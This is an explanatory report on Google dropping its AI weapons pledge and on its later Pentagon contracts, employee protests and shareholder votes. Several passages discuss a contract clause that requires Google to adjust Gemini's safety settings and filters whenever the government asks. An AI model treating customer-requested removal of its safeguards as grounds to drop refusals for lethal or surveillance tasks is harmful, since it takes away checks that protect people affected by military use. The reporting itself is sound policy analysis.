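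The argument about consequences also depends on how Google compares with other suppliers. Soldiers are worse equipped without Google only if its product is better than what they can buy elsewhere, and civilians are safer only if Google is more careful than its competitors, which Project Nimbus gives reason to doubt. Better software also would not necessarily prevent mistakes caused by bad information. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the United States may have struck an Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data.

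The old weapons ban arguably allowed some defensive work, such as systems that shoot down missiles or unmanned drones, because their principal purpose isn't to injure people. The right of democracies to defend themselves justifies sales only to democracies, and Fleischer would "love to read the list" of countries Google counts as democracies.

### The DeepMind petition and the employment claim

Several hundred DeepMind employees signed a petition asking Google to restore its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance tools. More people signed it than the 2024 letter, but they were probably still a minority of the staff. Google has not restored the ban.

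An anonymous engineer who helped organise the petition later lost their job and is now suing Google in a UK employment tribunal. Foxglove, a non-profit that supports the engineer, gives their side in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*. The engineer had used internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's supply of technology to the Israeli military. Meetings with human resources gave the engineer the strong impression that Google was discouraging criticism of the new AI Principles. After the engineer handed out more flyers, Google dismissed them, in October 2025 according to Foxglove or in September according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*.

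The engineer's claim is for unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and mistreatment of a whistleblower. The engineer says they were warning colleagues and managers that Google was failing in a legal obligation to prevent genocide. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate. The tribunal would have to decide why Google dismissed the engineer, not whether it was right to drop the pledge, and a win for the engineer would not restore the pledge.

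In May 2026, DeepMind staff in the UK asked management to recognise two unions, as part of an effort to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using their technology. DeepMind members of one of the unions, the Communication Workers Union, voted 98% in favour of the move, but the vote doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff have less leverage than they did in 2018.

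### Investors

Some Alphabet shareholders have also used the removal to argue for closer oversight. Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, says that more than 40 institutional investors formally raised concerns with the board about how Alphabet governs the use of its technology. Together, the investors manage $1.15 trillion across all their holdings, not just Alphabet. Reuters reported on their campaign in April 2026.

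The investors behind two proposals at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026 cited the removal in memos to other shareholders, but not in the proposals themselves.

In a proposal, Zevin Asset Management asked for a report on how gaps in Alphabet's data oversight could lead its products to facilitate government surveillance and targeting. Zevin's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) argues that the rewrite left investors with "no objective metrics" for when Alphabet will refuse work. This criticism is only partly fair, because the old bans also relied on Google's judgement of a technology's principal purpose or of accepted norms.

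According to Zevin, the Anti-Defamation League and its affiliate JLens opposed the proposal, calling it an attempt to stigmatise Alphabet's business with one country. Zevin replied that the proposal covers governments everywhere. The resolution does not name a country, though its supporting statement uses Project Nimbus as an example. In the *2026 Proxy Statement*, Alphabet's board recommended voting against the requested report, saying that existing safeguards, disclosures and committees dealt with the risks.

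The other proposal asked Alphabet to give its Audit Committee formal oversight of AI and its effects on human rights. Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the committee's charter in October 2025. *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), from SHARE, a Canadian group that promotes responsible investment, says shareholders are left wondering whether the board knew about the change to the AI Principles. The board answered that all its directors oversee AI strategy and risk, including risks to human rights. It also noted that Google was among the first companies to publish AI Principles, in 2018, but did not mention the 2025 rewrite or say whether directors had approved it.

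Both proposals failed, Zevin's with 6.01% of the vote and SHARE's with 3.73%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Insiders hold shares with ten votes each, which give them 58.9% of the voting power, so neither proposal could have passed without their support. But even without those shares, support would have been only about 18.5% and 11.5%, assuming insiders all voted with the board. Most outside shareholders evidently did not want these measures. Since neither proposal asked Google to restore the pledge, the votes are weak evidence of what shareholders thought of its removal.

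## What has Google done for military customers since, and did the removal make the difference?

Google has since supplied Gemini to the Pentagon's whole workforce for unclassified work. In April 2026 it also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Hundreds of employees protested and several resigned, with no visible effect on the contract. The 2018 pledge probably would not have stopped Google from selling access to Gemini, but it could have conflicted with the contract's requirement that Google adjust the model's safety settings on request. Pentagon pressure explains the contract's terms better than the removal of the pledge does.

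### From office work to classified networks

In May 2025, within four months of the rewrite, Google announced that two of its cloud products, including an appliance with no connection to outside networks, had clearance for secret-level Pentagon work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Customers could run Gemini on both products.

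On 14 July the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would develop AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for "a variety of mission areas". The office's head, Doug Matty, mentioned warfighting and intelligence as well as business systems.

The first large deployment, however, was mostly office software. In December, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini would be the first AI model on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the Pentagon's 3 million civilian and military personnel. The deployment was for unclassified work, such as summarising policy handbooks and speeding up contracts, though Google also listed "risk assessments for operational planning". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according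 to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). Project Maven, the drone contract that Google gave up after the 2018 protests, was also for analysing video. DefenseScoop (2025) quoted a Pentagon official who expected staff to take the models to "higher classification levels".

DeepMind's leaders defended this direction at a staff meeting in January 2026, telling employees that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. Accounts based on Business Insider's reporting differ on who said this. TechSpot attributes the phrase to Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, and Claw Times attributes it to Hassabis. Lue told staff that the "north star" for judging defence partnerships was whether "the benefits substantially exceed the risks". Since the rewrite of the principles, no ban limits that balancing test. Hassabis defended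 helping elected governments, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The contract Google signed three months after the meeting went far beyond those two areas.

### What the Pentagon may do with Gemini

Google signed the classified contract at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and Google described it as an amendment to an existing contract. The known terms come from people familiar with the agreement. The Information was the first to report most of these terms, and Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed its account.

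The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Militaries use classified networks for work that includes mission planning and weapons targeting, both of which can be lawful. The law also does little to limit surveillance. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say US authorities can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. In practice, this could amount to mass surveillance without breaking current law.

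Another clause addresses these worries. It states that Google's AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) describes this as a bar on such uses, which is too strong. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that the clause is not enforceable, because "should not" expresses an expectation, whereas "shall not" would impose a duty. The clause doesn't mention surveillance of people abroad. It covers target selection only where human oversight is lacking, so the Pentagon could use Gemini to propose targets for an officer to approve. It is unclear whether the oversight qualifier also applies to surveillance. If it does, the clause allows domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

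Google has no right to control or veto "lawful government operational decision-making", so if it disagrees with the Pentagon about what counts as appropriate oversight, it can't settle the question by blocking the use. This limit is unremarkable by itself, because few people would want a software supplier to approve military operations. Google could still object to an unlawful use if it found out about one, but it is unlikely to find out on a secret network.

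Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This may be the most important term, because a model's refusals can limit a customer even when its maker doesn't know what the customer is doing. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

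Google told Reuters that it was providing "API access to our commercial models" on industry-standard terms, and called this a responsible approach. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Customers can also run Gemini on hardware cut off from Google's systems, so API access doesn't necessarily mean that Google can see those requests. Google hasn't said publicly whether the Pentagon uses Gemini this way.

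### Why lawyers thought OpenAI got better terms

OpenAI had signed a classified contract with the Pentagon in February. Bullock judged Google's contract to be weaker because OpenAI's seemed to include a contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked, and did not appear to oblige OpenAI to adjust its safety filters. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

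The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine its assurances. If he is right about the surveillance guarantee, the Pentagon was willing to accept somewhat firmer limits than Google obtained. Public anger may be the reason OpenAI got them. The first version of its deal led to a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened it. According to TechSpot, the changes explicitly prohibited using OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans. Google signed its deal two months later, with much less public attention.

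### The drone contest Google left

Google has also turned down military work since the rewrite. It had entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was among those selected. On 11 February 2026 it told the government it was pulling out. Internal records show that the decision followed an ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* wrongly dates the withdrawal to the day Google signed the classified contract, which was eleven weeks later. The withdrawal became public that week.

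The early stages involved turning spoken commands such as "left" into digital instructions. Later stages required "target-related awareness and sharing" and following a mission from "launch to termination". This is close to the custom weapons work that the 2018 pledge ruled out.

The withdrawal is the best evidence that Google's reviewers can still stop a project without a ban to cite, but it is weaker evidence because Google did not say the review was the reason. It officially told the government that it lacked "resourcing", and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, without addressing questions about the review. Google had also submitted a proposal before its reviewers stopped the project. Even so, its decision was stricter than those of some competitors, as OpenAI and xAI stayed in the contest. Anthropic had also applied,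 having concluded that the work would not cross its red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it.

Google's spokesperson distinguished between giving the Pentagon access to models and developing custom ones for it. The classified contract mostly fits the first description, and the drone contest mostly fits the second. The duty to adjust safety settings makes the distinction less clear, because a model with filters altered for one customer is not quite the product everyone else buys.

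### The letter, the memo and the resignations

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that they included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. They argued that Google should reject all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Quartz (2026) reported that they also wanted Google to disclose its Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

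The letter's organisers said Google had proposed wording that would prevent Gemini from being used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. If so, Google wanted firmer limits than it accepted. The organisers thought even Google's proposed wording would be unenforceable, because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

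Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, answered staff in a memo the next day. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* quotes him as saying that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days and would continue to. He gave examples of earlier classified work, including cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare. These examples show that Google had done secret work before, but they are poor precedents for a contract that could include targeting. Walker agreed that AI was "not appropriate for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper oversight, and said Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". A DeepMind researcher complained to Beatrice Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

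Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist, had written a 25-page proposal for an alternative, with contract language and oversight mechanisms. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior colleagues reviewed it, but Turner says the senior staff never replied. Google signed a few weeks later, and Turner left on 9 June.

Others followed him or had already decided to go:

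- René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned over the contract. He wrote to colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.
- Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" when the news broke, resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI safely in classified settings, and that the company seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon used it.
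- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, left the same month. She had stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Her reasons were broader than the contract. As Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports, she also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and no longer believed that the technology would do more good than harm.

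The number of resignations may understate the discontent. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and policies against retaliation. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes her interview at length.

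Google also told the BBC that it reviews public sector contracts for compliance with its AI Principles and acceptable use policies. Its cloud policy forbids violent uses, yet under the reported terms the Pentagon may use Gemini for any lawful purpose, which includes planning an attack. Google has not explained how it reconciles the policy with those terms.

No public evidence ties Jeff Dean's departure from Google to the contract. Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2026, employees petitioned him to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed their red lines, and Turner persuaded him to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. In August, Axios reported that he was leaving with several colleagues to start a company. Google plans to invest in the new company, which makes a break over principle seem unlikely.

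### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

In 2018, protests by thousands of employees helped end Google's involvement in Project Maven. The 2026 letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, and Google kept the contract.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees' position, and that companies want to redirect money into AI, which they think may even replace engineers. She said tech workers had never organised particularly well because employers used to treat them so generously. She also said Google had learned from Maven and made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Nolan no longer works at Google, so she may know some of this only from former colleagues, but the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune also said many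 staff had not heard of the deal or the letter.

Timing also mattered. The Maven protesters opposed a contract that was due to expire, so Google could satisfy them by not renewing it. In 2026 Google signed within hours of the letter, so to satisfy the signatories it would have had to cancel a new agreement with a customer that had just punished another supplier for refusing similar terms.

### Would the 2018 pledge have stopped any of this?

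The answer differs from one piece of work to the next:

| Work for the Pentagon | Would the 2018 pledge have barred it? |
|---|---|
| Gemini for unclassified work on GenAI.mil | No, because it is a general-purpose model for mostly administrative tasks |
| The drone swarm contest | Probably, at least the stages that involved targets |
| Access to Gemini on classified networks | Probably not |
| Changing Gemini's safety settings on request | Yes, if the purpose was to help injure people |

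The weapons ban covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. That is not Gemini's principal purpose, whoever buys it. Google also signed the Nimbus contract while the pledge was in force. If the pledge permitted Nimbus, it probably would not have forbidden selling Gemini to the Pentagon.

The opposing case relies on the words "or implementation". An army that uses Gemini to select targets has implemented it in a way that directly facilitates injury, and Google can't claim it never considered this use, because the contract mentions target selection. Google also set a precedent when it left the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it had no assurance that the work would fit its principles. If it applied that standard consistently, it could not accept a secret contract that allows use for any lawful purpose. But Google had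 other reasons to leave JEDI, and it did not insist on such assurance for Nimbus.

The first argument is stronger on selling access, and the second is stronger on the safety settings. If the Pentagon asked Google to remove a filter that stopped Gemini from recommending whom to strike, Google's own engineers would be adapting a model for a lethal task, which the 2018 ban was meant to prevent. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has made such a request. If the pledge had still been in force, Google would have had a reason to leave the duty to change those settings out of the contract or limit it to non-lethal uses.

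### Other causes of the contract

The Pentagon was putting the same pressure on Google's competitors. Reuters had earlier reported that the Pentagon wanted leading AI companies to offer their models on classified networks without their standard restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the order in court. Google was competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defence cloud contracts, and could see that it might lose military business if it also refused.

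Google could also see that refusing might achieve little. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Beatrice Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have also agreed to such terms. Since so many suppliers agreed, one company's deletion of its pledge can't be the main explanation for these agreements. But Anthropic refused, so the pressure could be resisted, and it doesn't explain why Google apparently accepted weaker terms than OpenAI.

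The removal may have contributed less directly. If the pledge had still been on Google's website, its negotiators could have cited it as a public commitment when they asked for firmer limits. To accept weaker ones, Google would have had to break the pledge or delete it during the dispute over Anthropic, when employees and journalists were watching closely. By April 2026 Google had already deleted the pledge, so it no longer faced that choice.

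The deletion came about a year before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so it needs another explanation. According to AFP, Google had been steadily rebuilding its military business for years. That ambition probably led to both the rewrite and the contract, while the Pentagon's pressure did more to determine how few limits Google obtained.
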